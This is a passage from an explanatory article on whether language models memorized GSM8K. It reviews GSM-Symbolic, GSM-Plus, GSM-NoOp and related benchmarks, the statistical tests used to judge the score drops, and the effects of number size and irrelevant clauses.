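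The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much a model might have memorized. As explained above, recalling a share m of the answers produces a gap of m(1 − s), where s is accuracy on the variants. If recall caused the whole gap, Gemma 2 9B would have memorized 7.9/20.9, or about 38%, of the original answers. The share would be about 40% for GPT-4o-mini, which has a gap of only 3.3 points, and about 20% for Phi-2, which has the largest gap in the table.

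GPT-4o's tiny gap doesn't rule out recall either, since remembering a fifth of the answers would give it a gap of only about one point, compared with five points for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B's lack of a gap is therefore better evidence that it had not memorized many answers. But 100 original questions are too few to be sure, and in the rerun it had a gap of seven points.

### Changing names or numbers separately

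Mirzadeh and colleagues then generated sets in which only the names changed and sets in which only the numbers changed. Names here include people, places, foods and currencies. They show the results for six models:

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
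| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

Changing only the names did not lower scores on average, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. Changing only the numbers lowered scores by about two points on average, and changing both lowered them by about five. Scores also varied less from set to set when only the names changed. According to the abstract of the paper's later version, all models do worse when only the numbers change, but Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-medium did not.

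Mirzadeh and colleagues read the greater sensitivity to numbers as a sign of pattern matching. Someone who understands Sophie's question adds up the known toys and subtracts them from the total, whether she has 31 blocks or 57. If a model's success depends on which number appears, they argue, the model may be matching the question to similar ones in its training data and imitating their solutions rather than following a general procedure. They are also concerned that scores vary at all when only names change, which they would not expect from a pupil who understands the mathematics.

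One objection is that numbers are part of the calculation and names are not, so any solver that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, including a pupil, will be more sensitive to changes in numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues think such mistakes are too rare to matter much here. However, Długosz and colleagues found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and that only eight of their 20 gaps were statistically significant.

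Answer recall does not fully explain the pattern either. If it did, changing only the numbers should lower a model's accuracy as much as changing both names and numbers, since the stored answer is usually wrong in both cases. Phi-3-small did lose the same amount in both cases. But Phi-3-medium lost nothing with new numbers alone and 6.5 points with both changes, and Gemma 2 9B lost twice as much with both changes as with new numbers alone.

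One possible reason is that the familiar names help a model recognize a question and recall its solution pattern, which it can then apply to the new numbers. Changing the names as well would remove that help. This would be solution-pattern recall tied to the wording of particular questions, so the model would need to have seen those questions before. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because all the sets come from the same 100 templates, and a sharp drop in accuracy on a handful of them under the combined change could account for much of the difference.

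### GSM-Plus

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) had already rewritten all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, but without templates. It contains eight fixed variants of each question, 10,552 in total. GPT-4 drafted the variants and their answers, and human annotators checked them and revised about 19%.

One of the originals is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The eight variants change the question as follows:

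- Three change the numbers. One uses new numbers with the same number of digits, one uses longer numbers, and one uses decimals or fractions. In the first, Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs, she eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest for $3 each, so she earns $27.
- Two change the arithmetic. One adds a step, and the other gives Janet's earnings and asks for the price of an egg.
- One rewords the question.
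- One adds a statement that does not affect the answer.
- One removes a necessary fact, such as the number of eggs, so the correct response is to point out that something is missing.

GPT-4 scored 93.3% on the originals and 85.6% on the variants. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 73.6% to 61.2%, and Llama 2 70B from 56.7% to 40.0%. These drops average over all eight changes, some of which make the question harder or require a different kind of response, so they don't measure memorization. The models handled new numbers and new wording relatively well, but had much more trouble with changed arithmetic, irrelevant statements and missing facts.

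GSM-Plus includes a human comparison, which the GSM-Symbolic study lacks. People with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed a qualifying test scored 96.8% on the original questions and 98.8% on the variants. The changes did not lower these adults' scores, but this is weak evidence about how much a schoolchild's score would vary.

GSM-Plus has one fixed variant of each kind per question, so it cannot show how much a model's score depends on the particular numbers chosen.

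### Contamination or a lack of formal reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they require novelty to exclude memorized solutions. In their view, language models search for the closest examples in their training data and match the reasoning steps they find there. They say this goes beyond memorizing words but falls short of formal reasoning. This matching is close to solution-pattern recall. They separately suspect contamination, meaning that the training data included the GSM8K test questions themselves.

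The unusually high scores on the originals are stronger evidence of contamination than of a general lack of reasoning. A model that matches patterns but has never seen Sophie's question should do no better on it than on the variants, because all of them resemble the training examples equally. Without contamination, the gap could arise only if the variants were harder, which is possible given the numbers in Sophie's template.

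The spread between sets, however, cannot come from memorizing the variants, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had only just written them. It shows that the models are inconsistent. Whether that amounts to a lack of reasoning depends on how strict the standard is. In the later version, they say that an ideal reasoner who understands a question should get it right every time. Any spread fails that standard, but so would a person who understands the method and occasionally miscalculates.

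The differences between models also count against the explanation that the gap arises because language models in general cannot reason formally. If that were the cause, models of similar ability should have similar gaps. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 95.0% on the originals, and only GPT-4o-mini lost more than three points on the variants. Contamination would explain uneven gaps more easily, because it can differ between developers and training runs. Differences in how reliably the models calculate could also explain them.

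Both explanations could be true, since a model could have seen some of the test questions and rely on imitation for the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument that models don't reason formally depends more on their other experiments, in which adding relevant and irrelevant clauses to the questions caused much larger drops in accuracy.

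## Whether the drop is larger than chance and arithmetic would produce

Most models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic's variants than on the 100 original questions. This is evidence of contamination or weak reasoning only if the drop is larger than chance and harder arithmetic would produce. In the later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report that nearly every model's drop was statistically significant. Two reanalyses using other tests found significant drops in only three of 25 models and eight of 20, respectively.

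### The score on 100 questions is an estimate

The Apple team used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of several measurements with a fixed number. The measurements were a model's scores on the 50 new sets, and the fixed number was its score on the 100 originals. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 85.0% on the originals and averaged 80.7% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points between sets. The standard error of that average is 2.94/√50 = 0.42 points, so

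t = (85.0 − 80.7) / 0.42 ≈ 10

Anything above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a value of 10 looks overwhelming.

But this calculation treats 85.0% as exact, and it comes from only 100 questions. With other numbers in those questions, the model might have solved 81 or 88. The standard error of a score of 85% on 100 independent questions is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points. A two-sample z-test includes this uncertainty along with that of the 5,000 variants, which is 0.56 points if they are independent too:

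z = 4.3 / √(3.57² + 0.56²) ≈ 1.2

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly one time in four.

The t-test is far too sensitive for this comparison. Phi-3-mini would have shown a significant difference with any original score except 80 or 81. Generating 500 sets instead of 50 would have raised t to about 33 without adding any information about the originals. o1-mini scored only 1.5 points higher on the variants, but the same test gives a t of nearly 7, a significant improvement that neither contamination nor poor reasoning would explain.

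*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an ICLR blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, reanalysed the published GSM-Symbolic scores. It used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a difference this large would arise if a model were equally accurate on the original questions and the variants. At the 5% level, Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 did significantly worse on the variants, Llama 3 8B did significantly better, and the other 21 models showed no significant difference.

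The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B probably come from the copying errors described above, which leaves Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct.

Ivanova and colleagues also argue that the spread in scores between sets is unsurprising. The instruct version of Llama 3 8B scored 74% on the originals and between about 69% and 81% on the 50 sets. The 95% confidence interval for 74 correct answers out of 100 is about 65% to 82%, which includes the scores on all 50 sets.

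### Fifty versions of a question are not fifty questions

The z-test also has a weakness, because it treats the 5,000 variants as independent questions. A model that always solves 80 of the 100 templates and never solves the other 20 will score exactly 80% on every set, and its 5,000 answers will contain no more information than 100 answers would.

Real models are partly like this. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and counted the templates on which a model got every version, including the original, right or every version wrong. Gemma 2 27B had 56 such templates out of 100, and Phi-3-mini had 33.

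The published spread in Phi-3-mini's scores gives a rough measure of how much its accuracy depends on the template. If its answers were independent, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.95 points, but it was 2.94. The ratio of the variances is 2.94²/3.95² = 0.55, so the other 45% of the variation in its answers comes from differences between templates. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of questions per template and ρ is that 45% share. Here the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.45, or about 23, so the 5,000 variants provide about as much evidence as 220 independent questions would of how Phi-3-mini does on questions of this kind in general.

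The z-test ignores clustering, which makes its standard error too small, and pairing, which makes it too large. Each original comes from the same template as its 50 variants, so comparing within templates removes the differences in difficulty between templates. A simple way to do this with the published figures is to treat the originals as a 51st set. If the originals' numbers are an ordinary draw from the templates, the original score should typically differ from the average of the other 50 sets by 2.94 × √(1 + 1/50) = 2.97 points.

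| Calculation for Phi-3-mini | Standard error of the 4.3-point drop | Drop divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, original score treated as exact | 0.42 | 10.3 |
| z-test, all questions treated as independent | 3.61 | 1.2 |
| Originals treated as a 51st set | 2.97 | 1.4 |

Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but it still doesn't support this result. Without the base models in the five suspect pairs, the 51st-set calculation gives a significant drop for six of the 20 remaining models, one of them barely significant. The calculation applies only to these 100 templates, and results might differ on other GSM8K questions.

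### Twenty-five models are not twenty-five results

The Apple team counted 21 of the 25 models as having original scores on the high side. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. So the pattern across models seems hard to explain by chance, even if most of the individual drops could be luck.

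The models are not independent, because many are versions of one another, such as a base model and its instruct version, or the small, medium and large members of a family. Ivanova and colleagues therefore chose one model from each of seven families and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each change and its rank by size. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a decline.

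Even with one model per family, the results are still linked because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happen to be easier than the templates' typical numbers, all the models will tend to do worse on the variants. Using more templates would help with this problem, whereas testing more models would not.

These tests can detect a large enough effect. When Ivanova and colleagues applied them to the version of the benchmark that adds irrelevant clauses, every model did significantly worse.

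### The Apple team's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in two appendices. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they do not think extensive testing adds much to their main point, because they disagree about what to expect from a model that reasons.

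The Apple team expects an ideal reasoner to be perfectly consistent, so that it either solves a question in its original form and in every version with new names, or fails them all. They compare this to a pupil who can do all the grade-school questions on a test and none of the high-school ones. With ten of each, the pupil would score 50% every time, so it would be misleading to describe each answer as a coin toss. Gemma 2 9B, however, sometimes failed questions it had solved in their original form when only the names were changed. The team grants that people also make careless mistakes but expects very few on sums this simple, especially with scrap paper.

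This is a reasonable argument about consistency. A single wrong answer to a renamed question shows, without a significance test, that a model is not an ideal reasoner. But the argument doesn't support the claim that models do worse on variants than on originals. An inconsistent model's score on the originals is partly luck, so a difference between that score and its average on the variants could also be luck. This comparison therefore needs a significance test, especially when the models are very inconsistent.

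### A reanalysis question by question

Ivanova and colleagues could not pair each original with its variants, because the Apple team had published only overall scores. Długosz and colleagues had results for every question from their rerun, and they analysed them with a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups within the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + bV

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term u varies by template and represents how easy each one is for the model. The coefficient b is the effect of being a variant, and e^b is the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a correct answer, for example from 4:1 (an 80% chance) to 2:1 (67%).

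To find out how uncertain b was, they fitted the regression 2,000 times for each language model, each time to templates drawn at random with replacement. They kept all versions of a template together so that 50 variants of one template didn't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The drop was significant at the 5% level for eight of the 20 models. A simpler method they tried first found a significant drop for two more, but the fit had failed for one of those two.

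Eight significant results are probably too many, because with 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would come out significant even if no model had a real drop. The Holm-Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. Długosz and colleagues report both sets of p-values but rely on the uncorrected ones, because they are more interested in how particular models fail than in a conclusion about all of them.

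The other 12 models may also have had real drops. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B lost nearly the same amount in its instruct version (7.1 points, p = 0.078) as in its base version (7.6 points, p = 0.026), but only the base version's drop was significant. Długosz and colleagues describe the effect as much less prevalent than the Apple study implied, but with 100 original questions, a real drop of five points would usually not be significant.

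### Larger numbers

Even a significant drop could occur because the rewritten questions are harder, not because the model memorized the originals. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the template for Sophie's toys cannot produce its original question, which has 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls, because its ranges start at 100 and 85.

To estimate the effect, they had two models add numbers of different lengths and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. They then calculated each model's chance of getting all three sums in Sophie's question right, with the template's numbers and with smaller ones they considered closer to the original. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with the smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's published drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

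This estimate covers only one template, and an unusually inflated one. It also comes from bare sums, and the figure for Phi-3.5-mini probably overstates the model's arithmetic errors. The model got 82.1% of all the variants right, and many of them take more than three steps, so arithmetic errors cannot be making 18% of its answers wrong on typical three-step questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they had to widen the number ranges slightly to generate enough valid questions, but that "the range of numbers does not increase significantly" overall. They found fewer one-digit and two-digit answers in GSM-Symbolic than in GSM8K, and more three-digit answers. They also checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic.

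They take these figures to show that arithmetic hardly matters, but small error rates add up over several steps. If a question takes four steps and all four must be right, the chance of making no error is 0.989⁴ = 95.7% on GSM8K and 0.983⁴ = 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. This difference would account for about two points of Gemma 2 9B's drop, which was 7.9 points in the Apple study but only 3.4 in the rerun.

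Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so the share of numbers at or below some size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. They also report p < 0.001, but that test treats the numbers in 50 versions of a template as independent, a mistake their main analysis avoids. The mistake affects the p-value but not the measured difference between the published questions.

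They then measured each question's digit load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in its text. Sophie's question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62:

1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.1

One variant of the question about Sophie is about Valeria and uses the numbers 71, 47, 30 and 238. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers add up to 7.4, and each extra digit in a number raises the total by about 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, each increase of 1 in the total multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so going from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would roughly halve the odds.

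Adding digit load to the regression shows how much of the drop remains among questions with equally large numbers. These are the results for the eight models with significant drops:

| Model | Drop in points | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio after allowing for digit load (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 (< 0.001) | 0.31 (< 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
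| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7.9 | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 7.6 | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 2B, base | 7.0 | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Gemma 7B, instruct | 8.2 | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance in half the cases. The odds ratios suggest that larger numbers explain less than this. Phi-3.5-mini's estimate moves a long way towards 1, which would mean no effect, but Gemma 2B's moves only from 0.42 to 0.49 and loses significance because it was already close to the threshold. Digit load is also a crude measure that leaves out fractions, decimals and carrying, so it could miss some of the added difficulty.

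### Letting Python do the arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues also tested these eight models with four other prompts. Two rewrote the solved examples in plain language, one of them with separate sections for the given facts, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python function, which the researchers ran to get the answer, so the model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out.

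With the more structured code prompt, no model had a significant drop. With the simpler one, only Phi-3.5-mini did, at p = 0.0495. The change was largest for Phi-2:

| Prompt | Phi-2 on originals | Phi-2 on variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Simple code | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Structured code | 66.0% | 63.8% |

Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that Phi-2 has trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to do. They may be right, but recall could produce the same figures. A model that has stored the answers to the originals benefits from them much more when it writes out a solution in words than when it writes a function and the computer calculates the result. Under either explanation, the code prompt would raise the score on the variants more than on the originals. Phi-2 also gave no answer to many questions, but only with the standard prompt, and this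 has little to do with arithmetic.

For two models, the base version of Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop except patterns learnt from training data. With the standard prompt, which includes the usual solved examples for GSM8K, number size had little effect on either model. The drop was significant only with this prompt, which would fit a model that had learnt GSM8K questions in their usual format. With a simpler plain-language prompt, the two models still lost 5.5 and 4.3 points. Neither drop is significant, but they are not clearly different from the 7.9 and 6.9 points lost with the standard prompt. The researchers reached their explanation by elimination, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

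All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, so the counts are weak evidence about current frontier models. The statistical problems, however, would apply to any model tested on these 100 questions.

Giving models a calculator may not remove the whole effect of large numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) created GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. According to Długosz and colleagues, it shows that larger values often lead models to choose the wrong steps as well as to miscalculate. Larger numbers can therefore expose a real weakness in reasoning. A test for contamination still has to control for number size, because a model that had never seen the original questions would have the same weakness.

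### Searching for harder versions

Even if the numbers are no larger on average, some versions of a template can be much harder than others. In *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for the hard versions.

They collected 200 correct solutions that a model had written for other versions of the template, and for each one they averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. They then measured how far the average for a solution to a new version lay from this group. A large distance usually means that the solution has gone wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, an incorrect solution was farther from the group than a correct one 80% of the time.

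The search starts with one version of the question and changes one name or number at a time. A low-compute estimate based on the question's text removes most of the candidates. The model answers 16 of the rest, and the 16 versions with the largest distances advance to the next round. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the remaining versions right on the median template.

Accuracy fell further below the original GSM8K score across all the versions the search tried than across the same number of random versions. The drop was 17.6% versus 9.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 9.0% versus 2.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that random sampling overstates how robust models are. They suggest that the models rely on superficial cues and may have seen the original questions.

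The search is a good way to find a model's weak points, but the larger drop is not evidence of contamination. A model that has memorized nothing and solves 90% of a template's versions still fails the other 10%, and the search can find those. The original questions were not selected this way, so the two scores are not comparable. The distance also comes from the model's own solution, so it partly detects that the model has already failed instead of measuring how hard the question is.

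How much accuracy varies within a template matters more for a test of memorization. Mondorf and colleagues sorted the versions from the search into 20 groups by distance. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy stayed above 80% in the first 16 groups but fell to 42% in the last. Questions with the same logic can therefore differ in difficulty for a model, and a fair comparison depends on where the original falls within that range.

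### A procedure for comparing originals and variants

1. Use as many different original questions as possible. With Phi-3-mini's level of variation, 50 variants of each of 100 questions give a standard error of 3.0 points. One variant of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions would give about 1.1 points, with roughly half as many questions to run.
2. Check that every template can produce its original question, and draw new numbers with the same number of digits as the old ones.
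3. Run the originals and variants with the same model version, prompt and grading software, and keep the result for every question.
4. For each template, score the original as 1 or 0 and subtract the share of its variants that the model solved. If the model solved the original and 40 of 50 variants, the difference is 0.2. The average of these differences is the variant gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of templates.
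5. Repeat the analysis with a measure of number size included, and look at how far the estimated gap moves as well as whether it stays significant.
6. Report a confidence interval for each model and correct for the number of models. Do not count several models' drops on the same questions as independent confirmations.

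## Adding clauses, relevant and irrelevant

The Apple team added two kinds of clause to its questions: relevant clauses, which require more work and change the answer, and irrelevant clauses, which leave the answer unchanged. Both kinds lowered most models' scores, but neither drop is good evidence that a model has memorized the benchmark.

### Clauses that add work

Mirzadeh and colleagues edited the GSM-Symbolic templates to make three more sets of questions. GSM-M1 removes one clause from each question, GSM-P1 adds one and GSM-P2 adds two. One template asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call:

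- GSM-M1: every minute costs $0.60, so the call costs $36.
- GSM-Symbolic: after 10 minutes, the price drops to $0.50 per minute. The call costs 6 + 25 = $31.
- GSM-P1: after 25 minutes, the price drops again, to $0.30. The call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24.
- GSM-P2: bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, so the call costs $18.

| Model | GSM-M1 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
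| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 79.5% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Adding two clauses cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy nearly in half but did not lower o1-preview's. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the downward trend as very consistent across all models, although they acknowledge in their appendix that o1-preview did well at every level.

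GSM-Symbolic also reports that accuracy falls faster as clauses are added, and considers this consistent with pattern matching. If a model handled each clause correctly with the same probability, each added clause would multiply its accuracy by the same factor. For Phi-3.5-mini, the factors for successive clauses are 0.94, 0.79 and 0.69. But these are not rates per step, because some clauses add more work than others. In the phone question, the first price drop takes the solution from one arithmetic operation to four, and the second takes it to seven. Other templates will differ, and the paper notes that a clause does not always add exactly one step.

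Scores also vary more from set to set as the questions get longer. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation rose from 3.4 points on GSM-Symbolic to 6.3 on GSM-P2, which the team takes as a sign that finding a matching pattern becomes harder. Chance explains some of the increase, since the standard deviation of a score on 100 independent questions is 3.8 points at 82% accuracy and 5.0 points at 45%.

Adding a relevant clause deliberately makes a question harder, so a model would do worse whether it relied on a stored answer or method or had never seen the question. Putting eight solved questions from GSM-P1, which are slightly shorter than those in GSM-P2, in the prompt did not raise scores on GSM-P2. Training Phi-3.5 on GSM-P1 lowered its scores on GSM-P2.

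### Clauses that should change nothing

Shi and colleagues had already tested the effect of irrelevant information in 2023 with GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), which adds an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K questions. Accuracy fell sharply, but it recovered somewhat when the prompt told the model to ignore irrelevant information, or when the model solved each question several times and gave its most common answer.

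*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports less success with such an instruction, which did not consistently help Llama 2 70B on GSM-IC. Accuracy rose by about 10% to 12% when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the question and then solved that shorter version. Irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the question lowered accuracy more than random ones did.

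Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp by adding clauses to the GSM-Symbolic templates. The clauses are on topic and look as if they might matter, but they call for no calculation, so they are called "No-Op," short for "no operation." In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

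| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruct | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 65%. This appears to be Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test, rather than from its score on GSM-Symbolic.

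Even o1-preview, which coped well with relevant clauses, made some odd mistakes with irrelevant ones. In one question, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The task is to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. In another question, the task is to find how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins if the buyers plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The donation does not affect what they pay, so the difference is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

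Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean. For example, they say that models often treat a "discount" as a multiplication, whatever the context.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The Apple team then tried to help the models by changing the eight worked examples before each question. In one experiment (NoOp-Symb), all eight examples were versions of the question being tested, with different values and no irrelevant clause. The prompt for the kiwi question would therefore show the correct steps eight times. In another (NoOp-NoOp), the examples were eight different GSM-NoOp questions with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clauses.

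Neither change recovered the lost accuracy for the main models in the comparison. With the NoOp-NoOp examples, Llama 3 8B scored about the same as before and Phi-3 scored slightly lower. But some models that were weaker on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic did much better with the NoOp-Symb examples. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this notable but do not explain it.

The NoOp-Symb results don't fit a simple version of the pattern-matching explanation. A model that copied the steps from the eight examples in its prompt would ignore the small kiwis and get the right answer, which may be how the weaker models improved. The models that still failed added a step that none of those examples contained.

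### Whether the drop is evidence of contamination

To explain the GSM-NoOp drop, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learn from questions that contain only the information needed to solve them, and that some of those questions have phrases similar to the added clauses that do call for a subtraction. A model would then learn to use every number, and to subtract when it reads that some of the kiwis are different. This is a form of solution-pattern recall, but it doesn't require the model to have seen any GSM8K test question, and Mirzadeh and colleagues do not claim that leaked test questions cause the drop.

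The results also make leaked test questions an unlikely reason that models do so much worse on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-Symbolic. Both benchmarks use new names and numbers, so a memorized answer wouldn't help on either. A memorized method for a particular question should even help on GSM-NoOp, because applying it unchanged still gives the right answer.

In the published results, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B lost almost no accuracy when names and numbers changed, but they lost 31.8 and 56.0 points on GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant clauses. If contamination were the main cause of these losses, models that handled the changed names and numbers should also have handled the irrelevant clauses well.

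*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument about training data more directly. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, generates new problems from graphs in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program fixes the path that leads to the answer, then adds other quantities as distractors.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The solver must find how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is 4, and it doesn't depend on the clause about the Engineering Campus.

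The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, on 30,000 problems each, with or without distractors. These are the shares of new problems, of up to 15 steps, for which every step in the model's solution was correct:

| Training problems | Test problems without distractors | Test problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

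The model trained without distractors lost 46 points on problems it could not have seen before, so a large drop can occur without contamination. The model trained with many distractors lost only about four points. This supports the Apple team's suggestion that models do badly because their training questions rarely contain unnecessary information, but it counts against the team's conclusion that fine-tuning cannot easily fix the problem.

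This result comes from one small model and very formulaic text. The training also didn't carry over well to longer problems. On those with more than 15 steps and distractors, the model trained with many distractors got only 18.6% right.

Much larger models also did worse on GSM-DC as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen. Grok-3-Beta's share fell from 43% to 19%. Final answers were correct more often than these figures suggest, because the scoring rejects a solution if any step is wrong.

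### Whether the clause is really irrelevant

A different objection is that a sensible reader might think the extra clause is meant to affect the answer. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post published the same month as the Apple paper, makes this argument about the kiwi question. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to say only what is relevant. If a reasonable person asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five are small, the listener may infer that the small ones don't count, perhaps because a proper kiwi must be a certain size.

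This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. In the question about loaves and muffins, the donation comes after an "if," so it looks like a condition that should affect the answer. But Liam's question is about what he should pay now, and nobody would expect a shop to charge him last year's prices.

Human results on GSM-Plus also suggest that people can usually ignore such statements. If an eighth of the variants the adults answered had an irrelevant statement, their overall score of 98.8% means they got at least 90% of these right. However, the GSM-Plus statements may be easier to dismiss than those in GSM-NoOp, and GSM-NoOp has no published human score.

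The objection also overlaps with the Apple team's own explanation. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a model trained on them would reasonably treat every number as relevant. Whether this is poor reasoning or a fair reading of the question depends partly on whether the model stops doing it when shown that some statements are irrelevant. The NoOp-NoOp examples should have made this clear, but they did not help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3. That is evidence against the objection for these two models, but they are small, so it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

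An independent re-test, published as a forum post in March 2026, tested the objection by removing ambiguous clauses. The Apple team had not released GSM-NoOp, so the testers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. Of these, 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and the testers kept only the 117 classified as truly irrelevant.

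One accepted clause offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. Another mentioned three unpaid days off that Luis had taken in February, but the question was about a later month. In a rejected clause, a review found that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points each, not three. This could easily change his total, so a model that adjusts the total is not wrong.

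The testers ran GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the usual eight examples. With all 945 clauses, scores dropped about as much as in the Apple study. With the 117 audited clauses, they dropped 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The testers conclude that it was reasonable for the models to use information that might matter.

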